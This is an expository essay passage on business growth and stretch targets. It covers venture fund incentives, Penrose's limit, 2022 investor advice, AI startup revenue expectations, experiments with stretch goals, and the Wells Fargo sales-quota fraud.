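| 5% | 12.6 times | 373 |
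| 7% | 33.7 times | 269 |
| 10% | 142 times | 191 |

After *n* weeks at 7%, 100 users become 100 × 1.07ⁿ. That number passes eight billion when

n = ln(80,000,000) ÷ ln(1.07) ≈ 269 weeks

which is a little over five years. Revenue runs into the same trouble. Graham calculates that a startup making $1,000 a month and growing at 5% a week would be making $25 million a month after four years. After another four years at that rate, it would be making more than $600 billion a month, which no company has come near.

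Graham doesn't expect any startup to keep growing this fast. In his account, a successful startup grows slowly while the founders work out what to make, then quickly, then slowly again as it runs into the limits of its markets and its own organization. On a chart, this growth looks like a stretched S. The weekly target applies to the fast phase in the middle.

The S-curve shows that growth has to slow down, even for a founder who grows the company as fast as physically possible, so it isn't evidence that anyone wants growth to slow. Looking at the investors who fund the growth gives a better idea of its purpose.

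### What a fund needs from its companies

A venture firm usually invests through funds that last about ten years, and it has to return the money to its own investors by the end of that time. Shares in a private company are hard to sell until the company is bought or lists on a stock market. Investors could ask for a share of the profits instead, but Graham explains that the people who control a private company can easily hide its profits, for example by buying overpriced parts from a supplier they own. In a sale or listing, the founders can't get rich unless the investors do too.

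The fund's fixed life makes fast growth valuable in itself. In another footnote, Graham compares a company that grows 5% a week for four years with one that grows 1% a week, which would need 19 years to get as big. A ten-year fund would have closed long before then, though a family that owned the slower company might be happy to wait.

Funds also depend on a few very large successes. Graham writes that all the returns come from the biggest winners, which is only a slight exaggeration. A fund can therefore want its companies to take risks that make little sense for their founders.

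Suppose a fund invests $5 million in each of 20 companies for a 20% stake, and each company's founder holds 40%. Each company can grow carefully and sell for $20 million, or it can spend everything on fast growth, which gives it a one-in-ten chance of selling for $500 million and otherwise leaves it worthless. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is typical.

| | Careful growth | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
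| Sale price of one company | $20 million | 10% chance of $500 million |
| Founder's share | $8 million | 10% chance of $200 million |
| Fund's average return per company | $4 million | $10 million |
| Fund's average return on all 20 | $80 million | $200 million |

The fund has invested $100 million, so it loses money if the companies grow carefully and doubles its money on average if they gamble. But if the gambles succeed or fail independently, there is a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) that all 20 companies fail, and a 27% chance that exactly one succeeds and the fund only gets its money back. Many venture contracts let investors recover what they put in before anyone else gets paid. Under those terms, careful growth would return $100 million to the fund, which is still no gain.

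The founder has only one company. The gamble pays the founder $20 million on average, compared with $8 million from careful growth, but nine times out of ten it pays nothing. If the founder has $200,000 in savings and values each doubling of wealth equally, the gamble is worth the same to them as a guaranteed total wealth of about $400,000 (0.2^0.9 × 200.2^0.1 ≈ 0.4, in millions of dollars). Careful growth would leave the founder with more than $8 million.

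Some founders would gamble anyway. Graham notes that the first million matters more to most people than the next, but that the difference is smaller for the young and ambitious. He also agrees that most people shouldn't try to start a startup, and he doesn't object to programmers who run a software business more like a restaurant. The reply *Startups and growth* also treats the kind of company he describes as one model among others.

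The target in the example comes from the *embedding plan*, the larger plan that a goal serves, which also includes other aims. The fund plans to return a multiple of $100 million within ten years, and fast growth suits that plan. The founder might plan to run a good company and never worry about money again, and much slower growth would be enough for that.

### Penrose's limit on the rate of growth

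Fast growth is also hard on the people who have to manage it. In *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959), the economist Edith Penrose argued that a firm's size has no fixed limit, because a firm that has filled one market can move into another, but that its managers limit how fast it can grow. To expand, a firm needs managers who know it well and have worked together. Even able new hires lack this experience, so the existing managers have to train them and learn to rely on them while also running the current business. Once the newcomers have settled in, the firm has more managers to plan the next expansion.

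A simplified version of the argument gives a formula. Let *s* be the share of the managers' time that the current business leaves free, and *c* the manager-years needed to absorb one new manager. If the firm needs managers in proportion to its size, it can grow each year by at most

g = s ÷ c

A firm with 50 managers, each with a fifth of the year free, has ten manager-years to spend on newcomers. If each newcomer takes half a manager-year, the firm can absorb 20 of them and grow by 40%. If it hires 50, either their training or the current business will suffer.

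Growth of 40% a year is only about 0.65% a week, far below Graham's 5–7%. Software companies can escape Penrose's limit for a while, because a program can serve ten times as many users without ten times as many managers. Later they need people for sales, support and other work, and the limit starts to apply. Graham comes close to this argument in a footnote. He observes that big companies could in principle avoid the limits of their markets by entering new ones, but they don't seem able to do so freely, so internal limits ultimately cause the slowdown.

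*Firm Growth and the Job Satisfaction of the Startup Workforce* (Bort, Wiklund and Yu, 2025) provides some evidence of the strain, using data from 7,962 employees at 263 startups. Job satisfaction was highest where staff numbers grew moderately and lower where they grew very fast. Sales growth affected satisfaction indirectly, through problems with managers' performance. Overstretched managers are what we would expect from Penrose's argument, although satisfaction isn't a direct measure of her limit.

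Penrose's limit concerns what a firm can do, and a firm trying to maximize growth would face it too, so the limit doesn't by itself make a growth goal bounded. Firms can exceed it for a time, but this leads to mistakes and confusion, as it may have at Toyota before its recalls. A firm that has the money and customers to grow faster, but slows down to avoid these problems, is treating growth as a bounded goal.

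### What founders heard in 2022

If growth targets serve a larger plan, they should change when the plan does, even at companies that can still afford to grow. Something like this happened in 2022, when central banks raised interest rates to bring down inflation.

Higher interest rates hurt fast-growing companies in particular, because most of their profits lie far in the future. A profit of $100 million in ten years is worth about $82 million today at an interest rate of 2%, but about $46 million at 8%. A company that loses money for years to be bigger later is therefore a worse investment at the higher rate, even if it grows as planned.

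In May 2022 Sequoia Capital, one of the best-known venture firms, presented *Adapting to Endure* (2022) to the founders of companies it had funded. The slides reported that the Nasdaq stock index had fallen 28% since November, while an index of unprofitable technology companies had fallen 64%. The price investors paid for each dollar of a software company's revenue had halved in six months. Sequoia's partners told the founders that the market would soon stop rewarding very fast growth at any cost.

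Sequoia asked each company to work out what it could cut from its projects, research and marketing, and to be ready to make the cuts within 30 days. Roelof Botha, one of the partners, recalled being chief financial officer of PayPal in 2000, when the company had seven months of money left and began charging fees. Another partner, Alfred Lin, had worked at the shoe retailer Zappos, which had nearly run out of cash in 2001. Zappos had a daily report on its cash, whereas most companies have one on sales. In June the firm followed up with presentations on surviving the next three years. Mathews (2022), in *Read Sequoia's newest presentations to portfolio companies on how to survive*, summed up the firm's message as "cash".

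Y Combinator sent its founders a letter in the same month as Sequoia's first presentation. Silicon Florist's *RIP Good Times 2.0* (2022) reprints it. The letter told founders to plan for the worst and make sure their companies could survive 24 months without raising money. It said their goal should be to get to "Default Alive". A startup is default alive if it will become profitable on the money it already has, assuming its costs stay level and its revenue keeps growing at the present rate.

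A startup with $3 million in the bank and monthly revenue of $100,000 that grows 5% a month will run out of money in the twelfth month if it spends $400,000 a month. It would need about $5.4 million to reach profitability at that rate of spending. If it cuts spending to $250,000 a month without slowing its growth, it breaks even after about 19 months and uses only $1.7 million. The cuts will probably slow its growth somewhat, and the letter asked founders to accept that.

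The advice also applied to companies with plenty of cash. Doug Leone, another Sequoia partner, told founders to focus as if they had six months of money left, however much they had. Even a founder trying to maximize growth would have slowed down as money became scarce, but not while the company still had plenty.

The investors still wanted growth. Y Combinator told founders that they could often gain market share in a downturn just by staying alive, and Leone described cuts as a way to run faster. The investors may well have wanted as much growth as possible over ten years. Their advice shows only that how much growth they wanted in any one quarter depended on what it cost and whether the company would survive it.

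### What investors ask of AI startups

By 2025 investors were asking for fast growth again, especially from AI startups. Their usual measure is annual recurring revenue (ARR), the subscription revenue a company can expect over the next 12 months. For years their rule of thumb was that once a software company reached $1 million in ARR, it should triple that figure in each of the next two years and double it in each of the three after that, reaching $72 million after five years.

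*Revenue Growth That Impressed VCs in 2021 No Longer Cuts It* (Walker, 2026) quotes Hemant Taneja of the venture firm General Catalyst as saying that growing revenue from $1 million to $3 million to $9 million was "not interesting". Tripling in a year is about 2.1% growth a week, so even the old standard for an outstanding company was well below what Graham considered good for a startup in its first months.

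Other figures also show a higher bar. In Walker's *1M ARR No Longer Gets You Series A Meetings in 2025* (2026), the median company raising its Series A, usually its first large round of venture funding, had about $1 million in ARR in 2021, $2.3 million in 2024 and $2.8 million in 2025. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) looked at AI companies it had spent significant time with. Within a year of first charging customers, the median company selling to businesses had passed $2 million and the median consumer company had reached $4.2 million. Venture firms spend time with companies that already look promising, so these medians are probably well above those of AI startups in general.

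Y Combinator's own numbers have risen too. In late 2025 its president, Garry Tan, said in Andrew Warner's interview *Garry Tan* that revenue at its startups had grown by an average of at least 10% a week for more than a year. The earlier average was probably 2–4%, which suggests that most startups never reached the rate Graham called good. In *YC's Record Breaking W26 Demo Day Recap*, lobstercap gives an average of 14% for the winter 2026 group. A company growing at that rate would be about 910 times as large after a year, so it won't last either. The post *Generative AI is not causing YCombinator companies to grow* disputes that AI is behind the change, and a commenter there pointed out that outsiders can't reproduce Tan's analysis.

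The most extreme demand comes from an a16z investor, who said that $2 million in annual recurring revenue (ARR) within three months used to be impressive, and "Now we expect it within ten days." Carta's *2M ARR in Ten Days The New AI Standard VCs Demand* treats the remark as a provocation. Such a demand might make sense for giant venture funds, but Carta, whose software tracks who owns shares in startups, estimates that more than 95% of funds aren't that large.

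These demands are still thresholds. A company needs enough ARR to get a meeting, raise a round or list on the stock market. *Is T3D2 Dead?* (Tunguz, 2025) reports that the revenue expected for a listing has risen from $100 million to $300 million. But founders can no longer be sure where the thresholds are. According to Madrona's *The New Rules for Fundraising in the AI Era*, the old rule was ambitious but clear, while the new bar is higher and less clear. It also depends partly on how fast rival startups are growing. A founder might happily stop at a known number, but one who doesn't know how much is enough has good reason to aim for as much as possible.

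Pressure to meet a target also affects how companies count revenue. The Information reports that some young AI startups go from nothing to $2 million in ARR within months, but investors who look closer often find that the revenue comes from one or two large customers. In many cases the customer is a consulting firm that is only testing the product. Outlook Business' *Revenue, Retention and Supernova Growth* describes a dispute in which the AI startup Emergent had projected its recent monthly revenue over a year, though its customers hadn't committed to paying for a full year. By that method, one month with $500,000 of usage becomes $6 million in ARR. This is close to the kind of trickery that Graham ruled out in his footnote.

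### Startups that expand early

Saerom Lee, a management professor at the Wharton School, founded a technology company while in college. His investors told him to move fast, outpace his competitors and avoid bureaucracy. He told Knowledge at Wharton that he spent the company's cash on expansion without thinking carefully about strategy, and that the company failed as a result.

He later tested the advice with a colleague. Lee and Kim (2024), in *When do startups scale?*, define scaling as committing resources to carry out the core idea and reach more customers. Companies don't announce when they start scaling, so Lee and Kim used job advertisements, assuming that a startup had begun to scale when it first advertised for a manager or a salesperson. Their data covered 6.3 million postings by more than 38,000 American startups founded after 2010.

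On average, startups began to scale after four years. Those that began within six to 12 months of their founding were 20% to 40% more likely to fail. If 30 of every 100 comparable startups failed, 36 to 42 of every 100 early scalers would fail. Lee and Kim found no evidence that early scaling made a sale or a stock market listing more likely.

Their explanation is that a startup that scales early is less exposed to rivals who might copy its idea, but more likely to commit to the wrong product. Startups that scaled early did less A/B testing, which means showing two versions of something to different users and comparing the results. Lee's example of a better approach is PillPack, an online pharmacy founded in 2013, which experimented for several years and began hiring heavily in 2016. It reached $100 million in revenue, and Amazon bought it in 2018.

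Startups weren't randomly assigned to scale early, so part of the difference may come from the kinds of founders and markets associated with early hiring. Platforms, for instance, scale early and fail more often than other startups. Lee also allows for exceptions, such as markets that only one company can win, though he doubts many businesses are in such markets.

The finding about sales and listings is the awkward one for the fund in the earlier example, which gambled to improve its chance of a big win. But a count of successes treats a $50 million sale the same as a $50 billion listing, and a fund earns most of its return from the huge ones. Fast expansion could be a mistake for most startups and still make money for a fund that holds shares in the right one, much as very high targets seem to help a few firms but not the typical one. Lee and Kim's results do give founders a good reason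 to wait before hiring their first salesperson.

### "The Ugly"

Even when the fund and the founder disagree, each has a plan that growth is supposed to serve. On June 18, 2016, Andrew Bosworth, a vice president at Facebook, posted a memo to his colleagues in which he treated growth as needing no such justification. The Next Web's *Top Facebook exec defended data collection in leaked 2016 memo* (2018) reproduces the memo in full.

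In the memo, which he called "The Ugly", Bosworth wrote that by connecting people, Facebook might save someone on the brink of suicide, but might also lead to a death by exposing someone to bullies, or help terrorists coordinate an attack. Facebook connected people anyway, because it regarded anything that connected more people more often as good in itself. He wrote that this justified all of the company's work on growth, including its "questionable contact importing practices", the ways it collected names from users' address books.

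He then set growth apart from the company's other work. In almost everything else, he wrote, staff had to justify their metrics and make sure they weren't missing a bigger picture, but connecting people was simply what Facebook did. Here a senior executive was openly describing growth as something to maximize literally. A growth team that took him at his word would have no reason to stop when it hit its number on Wednesday, or to reject any method that worked, except those that eventually drove users away.

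BuzzFeed News published the memo in March 2018, when Facebook was already in trouble because Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data on tens of millions of its users without their permission. Bosworth responded that he had never agreed with the post and had written it to start a debate. He called it one of the most unpopular things he had written at the company, and said that the argument it caused had improved Facebook's tools (Ortutay, 2018, *Facebook exec disavows his own his provocative memo*).

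In a statement quoted in BuzzFeed News' *Zuckerberg Says He Strongly Disagrees With "The Ugly" Memo*, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that he and most people at the company had also disagreed strongly with the memo and had "never believed the ends justify the means." He added that connecting people wasn't enough by itself, and that Facebook had changed its mission to include bringing them closer together.

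Zuckerberg was the principal, so his refusal to endorse the memo counts against treating Facebook's growth as a real exception to the bounded reading. But he could hardly have endorsed it that week, and the memo described what Facebook was already doing. In 2021 he promoted Bosworth to chief technology officer. Vanian (2021), in *Meet Facebook's new tech chief Andrew 'Boz' Bosworth*, described growth at all costs as a management style that Zuckerberg had championed.

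Hendrix (2021), in *Andrew Bosworth*, argues that Facebook went on doing what the memo had justified, and points to its role in the genocide of the Rohingya in Myanmar. In 2018, some writers had praised Bosworth for being willing to set out the worst consequences of his company's work. He told Axios in December 2021 that Facebook was adjusting its algorithms to consider how people felt about the time they spent there, as well as how long they stayed and what they clicked. That would be the kind of competing aim the memo had dismissed. But in the same interview he held individuals responsible for choosing to believe and share misinformation, and Hendrix concluded that his thinking had hardly changed.

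Neither man's statements can settle whether Facebook set any limit on growth. Better evidence would be cases where the company turned down growth without a regulator or a newspaper forcing it to. If there were few such cases, Facebook came close to constrained maximizing, with constraints that came mostly from outside the company.

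## Stretch goals: targets set beyond reach

Graham advises founders to choose a growth rate they think they can hit. A manager who sets a stretch goal instead chooses a result that nobody in the organization yet knows how to produce. Sitkin, See and colleagues call such goals "seemingly impossible" in *The paradox of stretch goals* (2011).

In the lecture slides *Stretch Goals*, Sitkin defines a stretch goal as one that seems impossible with the organization's current practices, skills and knowledge, even if nobody knows the real odds. It combines extreme difficulty with extreme novelty, meaning there is no known way to reach it.

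Suppose an airline needs 25 minutes to empty a plane, clean it and board the next passengers. The ground crew could probably meet a demanding target of 22 minutes by working a little faster. Southwest Airlines aimed for ten minutes, which a crew could not reach just by hurrying. Sitkin's other example is Toyota, where a demand to double fuel efficiency in the near term led to the Prius, its hybrid car.

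Stretch goals are common outside famous companies too. *Stretch goals have enduring appeal, but are the right organisations using them?* (See, Miller and Sitkin, 2023) reports a national survey in which about half the respondents said their employer had used one in the past 12 months. In health care, the goals concerned errors, waiting times, missed appointments and vaccinations, so the clinic manager might well receive one.

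### A ceiling out of reach

A stretch goal usually has a target number, and people don't have to go beyond it to meet the goal. If Southwest's crews turn a plane around in ten minutes, they have met theirs and don't need to reach nine. Many stretch goals also have an end date. *Stretch Goals & Distribution of Performance* cites Walmart, which decided in 1990 to double its number of stores and sell 60% more per square foot by 2000. Walmart's goal had at least two of the four limits that a goal may lack.

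A stretch goal does not have a good chance of success. Like the hospital with 65% of its patients waiting under 18 weeks, whoever holds one may look like a maximizer for years.

The holder of a stretch goal will probably fall short, so the target is a poor guide to how much is enough. It's more useful to know what the principal will do if the result is 60% or 90% of the target.

### What Google and General Electric accept

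Google sets objectives and key results (OKRs) each quarter and year, with about three measurable key results for each objective. At the end of the period, staff grade each OKR from 0 to 1. A team that planned to launch six features and launched three gets 0.5. According to Google's *Set goals with OKRs*, the company expects an average of 0.6 to 0.7 and treats 70% as success. Someone who regularly scores 1.0 should be setting harder objectives.

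What Matters' *Google's OKR Playbook*, which reprints the company's internal guidance, separates aspirational OKRs from committed ones. A team has to deliver a committed OKR in full and explain any shortfall. An aspirational OKR describes a result that the team doesn't yet know how to reach or lacks the resources for. Grades for aspirational OKRs should average 0.7 "with high variance", so a team with grades of 1.0, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 has had a normal quarter.

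A team that reaches 0.7 on an aspirational objective still has reason to keep working on it. A team that has launched four of its six features by the middle of the quarter is close to 0.7, but Google would surely like the other two. An unfinished aspirational objective also stays on the list for the next quarter. Google allows for the shortfall when it judges the result, but the team's effort is limited by the time left after its committed work. The team spends that time on its aspirational objectives in order of priority.

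Google also assumes that a team meeting all its objectives with people to spare is hoarding staff or aiming too low. Under the playbook, senior managers should move the spare people to groups that will use them better, which is roughly what Toyota does with the eighth worker on the line.

General Electric (GE), the American industrial group, separated the two numbers more formally. Jack Welch, its chief executive from 1981 to 2001, introduced stretch targets in the early 1990s because he was tired of managers haggling over tiny improvements. Bartlett and Wozny (1999), in *GE's Two-Decade Transformation*, quote his complaint about long negotiations to raise inventory turns (the number of times a year a company sells and replaces its stock) from 4.73 to 4.91, when he wanted ten.

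Each GE business therefore had a basic target, which its managers had to hit, and a higher stretch target, for which GE did not hold them accountable. Those who reached the stretch target received large bonuses or stock options. GE also adjusted the basic target for how the year had turned out, so that good managers wouldn't automatically be judged failures because of a recession.

GE missed both of the company-wide stretch targets it had set for 1995:

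| | 1991 | Target for 1995 | Result in 1995 | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating margin | 10% | 15% | 14.4% | 88% |
| Inventory turns | 5 | 10 | Almost 7 | Almost 40% |

The average of the last column is about 64%, which falls within Google's range. Welch was pleased. He said the company had learned faster by chasing "impossible" targets than it would have with "doable" ones, and he announced new targets for 1998.

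Some of Welch's remarks about stretch sound as if he wanted people to maximize. He wanted to ask everyone at GE, "How good can you be?", and he dismissed budgeting without stretch as nonsense. But he would accept a result that met the basic target, and GE also restricted how managers could reach it. Welch had top managers rated on GE's values as well as their numbers, and he wanted to remove those who always met their numbers by bullying their staff. He admitted that GE had too often tolerated such managers.

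Steve Kerr, who ran GE's management school, told an interviewer that stretch targets become a disaster if a company punishes failure, and that they can easily become an excuse for making people work 60-hour weeks. He called the target "a made-up number" whose purpose was to get people to think of better ways to work.

### Two profit targets for a simulated airline

Advocates of stretch goals chose GE and Southwest as examples because both companies succeeded. Management books rarely discuss companies that set an impossible goal and went bankrupt. To see what stretch goals do on average, researchers need to assign them to some people at random and compare their results with those of people who weren't given one.

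Gary, Yang and colleagues (2017) did this in two experiments, reported in *Stretch Goals and the Distribution of Organizational Performance*. John Sterman, one of the team, had also worked on the study of Analog Devices. Participants ran a start-up airline for ten simulated years, deciding each quarter how many planes to order, how many people to hire, what fares to charge, how much to spend on marketing and which services to offer. The simulation includes a limit on growth much like Penrose's. If the airline buys planes faster than it can hire and train staff, service gets worse, passengers leave and the airline loses money.

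Everyone started with the same airline, and the simulation involves no luck, so any difference in profit comes from the participants' decisions. They played three rounds of ten simulated years each. The first two were for learning, and the main results come from the third.

The participants in Study 1 were 134 managers taking an executive MBA, who worked in 50 teams of two or three. Half the teams read that their board wanted a total profit of $315 million over the ten years, and the other half read that it wanted $60 million. Ten teams ran out of time for the third round and one made a data-entry error, which left 39 to analyze.

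In Study 2, 59 students, most of them undergraduates, played alone for money. The stretch goal was $820 million and the moderate goal was $144 million, with smaller goals for each year from the third onwards. Each student got $5 for taking part, $2 for every yearly goal met and $6 for meeting the final one, up to $65 over the three rounds.

The researchers based the goals on pilot runs in which people had simply tried to make as much profit as possible. The moderate goal was about the median result, and the stretch goal was about what the best tenth had achieved. These are the results for the third round, in millions of dollars:

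| | Study 1, moderate | Study 1, stretch | Study 2, moderate | Study 2, stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 60 | 315 | 144 | 820 |
| Median profit | 120 | 6 | 138 | 185 |
| Mean profit | 113 | 144 | 149 | 359 |
| Standard deviation | 113 | 219 | 114 | 533 |
| Mean ÷ standard deviation | 1.00 | 0.66 | 1.31 | 0.67 |

In Study 1, half of the teams with the stretch goal made $6 million or less in ten years. The stretch-goal teams still had a higher mean profit than the moderate-goal teams, because a few of them did extremely well. Only 19% of the stretch-goal teams in Study 1 (about four teams) and 13% of the students with a stretch goal in Study 2 (about four students) met or nearly met the goal.

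None of the differences in mean or median profit was statistically significant. Even the gap between $6 million and $120 million could have been due to chance, because there were so few teams and their results varied so much. The difference in spread was significant in both studies. The last row of the table shows the mean divided by the standard deviation, a common way of adjusting returns for risk. On that measure, the stretch goal did significantly worse in Study 2. It also did worse in Study 1, but that difference could have been due to chance.

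So a board that set the stretch goal could expect a much wider range of outcomes, but couldn't count on higher profit. Gary and colleagues note that such a goal may suit an investor with many companies, such as a venture fund looking for a few big winners. A family with most of its wealth in one business would be wise to avoid it.

### Giving up on the number

Before each round, the students in Study 2 also reported how committed they were to the goal and how much risk they planned to take. Before the first round, commitment on a ten-point scale averaged 5.4 among students with the stretch goal and 5.8 among those with the moderate one, a difference small enough to be chance. By the start of the third round, it had fallen to 4.0 in the stretch-goal group and risen to 6.1 in the moderate-goal group.

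The students with the stretch goal also planned to take more risk (6.2 compared with 4.4). Their decisions were consistent with this, as they more often changed a fare, an aircraft order or some other decision by more than 30% from one quarter to the next. Both groups made small changes about equally often.

Gary and colleagues describe three kinds of outcome. A few participants found a strategy that worked, and success kept them committed. A middle group fell far short, gradually lowered their own goals to what they were already earning, and stopped looking for anything better. The rest came close to bankruptcy and turned to a survival goal. They avoided risk and made only small changes, which kept some in business but left most stuck near the bottom. A manager in this position can think "I'm not dead yet" instead of thinking about falling far short. The experiments didn't measure survival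 goals directly, so the explanation based on them rests more on earlier research than on the new data.

Simon described two responses to an aspiration level that is out of reach, which are to widen the search and to lower the level. The students appear to have tried both.

### A formula for the goal people adopt

The study uses a simple model of this retreat, which the MIT engineer Jay Forrester proposed in 1968. Let *G* be the goal that someone else assigns, *H* the person's past performance, and *w* their commitment to the assigned goal, from 0 to 1. The person's own aspiration level is then

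A = w × G + (1 − w) × H

Someone with full commitment (*w* = 1) aims for the assigned goal, as advocates of stretch goals assume. Someone with no commitment (*w* = 0) aims for what they have already achieved, so they are satisfied at once.

Gary and colleagues used each student's commitment score as *w* and the profit from the previous round as *H*. Take a student who rates their commitment at 4 out of 10 and made $183 million last time:

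A = 0.4 × 820 + 0.6 × 183 ≈ $438 million

The profit figure is invented, but $438 million is also the mean aspiration level that the researchers calculated for the stretch group, 47% below the assigned goal. The moderate group's mean was $117 million, only 18% below its goal.

The retreat can reinforce itself. In the data, commitment fell by about 0.3 points for each additional $100 million by which a student had missed the goal. If the student in the example makes $183 million again and commitment falls to 2 out of 10, the aspiration level drops to about $310 million. With a smaller gap between aspiration and profit, the student has less reason to look for a better strategy, and profit stays where it is.

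The model is plausible, but the figure of $438 million doesn't confirm it, because the researchers calculated that figure from the formula and never asked the students what profit they were aiming for. The calculation also rests on the strong assumption that a commitment of 4 out of 10 means giving the assigned goal a weight of 40%. The direct evidence is that commitment fell, and that it fell most among the students who had missed the goal by the most.

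### What the board never said

The experiments provide more evidence about people who have stretch goals than about people who set them. When a target looked out of reach, most participants didn't pursue it as far as was feasible. In practice, they set their own limit on the goal without the board's permission, and that limit was often low.

The teams didn't always stop at a target they could reach. In Study 1, the median team with a $60 million target made $120 million. This is some evidence against the idea that people ease off once they have enough, but the simulation gave the managers only one measure of success and nothing else to do with their time. Outside a simulation, people usually have other aims to turn to once they have met a goal.

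The fictional board in the experiments never told anyone whether it would be happy with $200 million, and it couldn't lower the goal when a team fell behind, as a real board might. At least 80% of participants missed the stretch goals, so Gary and colleagues ask whether such goals lead real companies to replace their chief executives more often.

The students' pay scheme was also much harsher than Google's or GE's. A student who made $700 million reached 85% of the stretch goal, which Google would consider excellent, but lost the $6 final bonus just like a student who went bankrupt.

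A rule like this encourages gambling. Suppose a manager can choose a safe plan that is certain to make $200 million, or a risky one with a 15% chance of making $820 million and an 85% chance of making nothing. The risky plan makes only $123 million on average. But if the bonus depends entirely on reaching $820 million, the manager should choose it, because the safe plan never earns a bonus. GE's basic target discourages this, because the risky plan becomes a poor choice if the manager must also make at least $150 million to keep the job. The experiments might have turned out differently with a basic target alongside the stretch one, and they are worth repeating that way.

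The stretch goals were also milder than those in Sitkin's definition. One in ten pilot participants had reached that level without any target, so it was achievable, although the participants weren't told this. An unheard-of goal might make people try something more original than a large change in air fares, but it's at least as likely that they would give up sooner.

### Who can afford to miss

Sitkin, Miller and See (2017) conclude in *The Stretch Goal Paradox* that stretch goals rarely work in practice. In their view, an organization should try one only if it has been doing well recently and has spare resources, such as money and staff. Recent success makes people more likely to see the goal as an opportunity, and spare resources let the organization absorb failed experiments.

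According to Sitkin's lecture slides, organizations with poor results and few resources are the most likely to adopt stretch goals, even though they are also the most likely to suffer from them. A company doing well sees no need to risk what it has, while one losing money hopes for a miracle. Sitkin compares the situation with Barack Obama's case for negotiating with Iran, which was that the United States was strong enough to recover if the talks failed.

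The effect of a stretch goal also depends on the kind of work. *Stretch Goals & Distribution of Performance*, an earlier version of the airline study, contrasts toothpaste with airliners. A company can try a new toothpaste in one region and drop it within months if nobody buys it, but an aircraft maker has to spend enormous sums before it has a plane to test. A stretch goal therefore leads to many cheap experiments with toothpaste, but may lead to a single expensive mistake with an airliner.

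These conditions all concern how much harm a missed target would do. If an organization can withstand a miss, its principal can accept a shortfall, but a company two months from bankruptcy may have no acceptable result except meeting the impossible target.

### The "Goals Gone Wild" dispute

Much of the case for ambitious goals comes from the psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham. From the 1960s on, they and others ran hundreds of experiments in which people with specific, difficult goals did better than people who were told to do their best. Most of the tasks were fairly simple and well structured. As Michael Shayne Gary and colleagues point out, the benefit shrinks as tasks get more complex, and running an airline is very complex.

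In 2009 Lisa Ordóñez, Maurice Schweitzer and two other business scholars argued in "Goals Gone Wild" that managers and researchers had overlooked the harm goals can do. Goals could distort people's attitude to risk, interfere with learning, make work less enjoyable for its own sake and encourage cheating. Xray Delta's *"Goals Gone Wild" Revisited* quotes Schweitzer as saying that goal setting is "wildly over-prescribed". One of the 2009 paper's cases was Enron, the energy trader that collapsed in the early 2000s. Enron rewarded its salespeople for how much revenue they brought in, whether or not the deals were sound.

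Locke and Latham replied in the same journal that year and accused the critics of poor scholarship. They objected that the paper relied on anecdotes and newspaper stories even though decades of systematic research were available, and they argued that the disasters came from using goals badly.

Enron's sales goals measured the wrong thing, revenue, so an easier target would still have rewarded unsound deals. The critics' handful of scandals also can't show how often goals lead to cheating. Gary and colleagues make the same complaint about advocates of stretch goals, who rely on collected examples of success.

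But critics also had experimental evidence. In a 2004 study by Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Bambi Douma, people made words from sets of letters and then graded their own work. Those who had missed a specific goal were more likely to overstate their score than those who had only tried to do their best, especially if they had missed it narrowly. This is evidence that the goal itself can encourage lying, even without a ruthless boss.

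The two sides disagreed less about stretch goals than their language suggests. Seijts and Latham (2005) had already called it "foolish and immoral" to set stretch goals, give people no means of reaching them and then punish them for failing. Their example was Lucent, a telecommunications company whose chief executive, Richard McGinn, was proud of the "audacious" goals he imposed on his managers. In 2000 he demanded results that they apparently could not deliver without some of them breaking the law. Seijts and Latham prefer learning goals for unfamiliar work. For example, an airline might ask its ground crew to find five ways to speed up boarding before it sets a target in minutes.

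Latham, who spent a career promoting difficult goals, thus agreed with Kerr about punishing failure. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much of the harm comes from the goals themselves and how much from the way managers use them.

Welch accepted less of the criticism. In the early 1990s GE owned Kidder, Peabody, a brokerage that accused one of its bond traders, Joseph Jett, of recording hundreds of millions of dollars in false profits. In TIME's *Interview with Jack Welch*, he scoffed at the idea that GE's emphasis on winning had anything to do with it, arguing that Jett had never cared about GE's earnings. He asked, "How can you tell an organization, 'Run slower'?"

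He may have been right about Jett, but a company can keep its ambitious target and tell people what will happen if they miss it, as GE did with its stretch targets.

### Eight products per household

Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, is the best-known case of a sales target leading to fraud. UNSW BusinessThink's *Why setting stretch goals is a double-edged sword* links the scandal to the harmful effects of stretch goals and to the aggressive targets the bank set for its managers.

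Wells Fargo wanted each household it served to hold eight of its products, such as a checking account, a savings account, a credit card and a mortgage. The average household had about six. In the 2010 annual report, John Stumpf, then chief executive, said the bank chose eight because "it rhymed with 'great.'" This was a made-up number in Kerr's sense, but managers didn't treat it as one. They turned it into sales quotas for branches and individual bankers, checked the results daily, and put heavy pressure on anyone who fell behind.

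An investigation for Wells Fargo's independent directors, published in 2017, found that some managers called the sales plans "50/50" plans because they expected only half the regions to meet them. Senior managers therefore knew, much as Google does, that many people would miss the target. But Google keeps its grades on goals separate from employee evaluations, while bankers at Wells Fargo could lose their jobs over a missed quota.

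Thousands of Wells Fargo employees met their sales targets by opening accounts without customers' permission, moving customers' money into them, and inventing email addresses to enroll people in online banking. In September 2016, federal regulators and the city of Los Angeles announced penalties of $185 million. The bank's review had by then found about 1.5 million deposit accounts and 565,000 credit card applications that customers might not have authorized. A wider review in 2017 raised the total to as many as 3.5 million accounts.

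The quota was bounded, since a banker could meet it by selling enough for the day. As with the English hospitals, the trouble was what people did to reach a fixed level. Wells Fargo had rules against opening accounts without consent and fired about 5,300 employees over roughly five years for breaking such rules, but it kept the quotas throughout. A banker could be fired for cheating or for missing the quota, and missing the quota was much easier to detect.

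Many of the fake accounts never held any money, so they raised the number of products per household without bringing in business. The bank's leaders can't have wanted such accounts for their own sake, so the fraud doesn't show that the goal had no limit.

In February 2020 Wells Fargo agreed to pay $3 billion to settle federal criminal and civil investigations into sales practices that went back to 2002. Stumpf had resigned in October 2016, and a regulator later fined him $17.5 million and banned him from banking for life. The Federal Reserve imposed the most unusual penalty. In February 2018 it barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 until it had improved its management and controls, and it didn't lift that limit until June 2025.

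## Targets that rise with each success

A Wells Fargo banker who met the quota was finished for the day, but in many companies a good result in one period also raises the target for the next. Such a rule is called a *ratchet*, after the toothed wheel that turns in only one direction.

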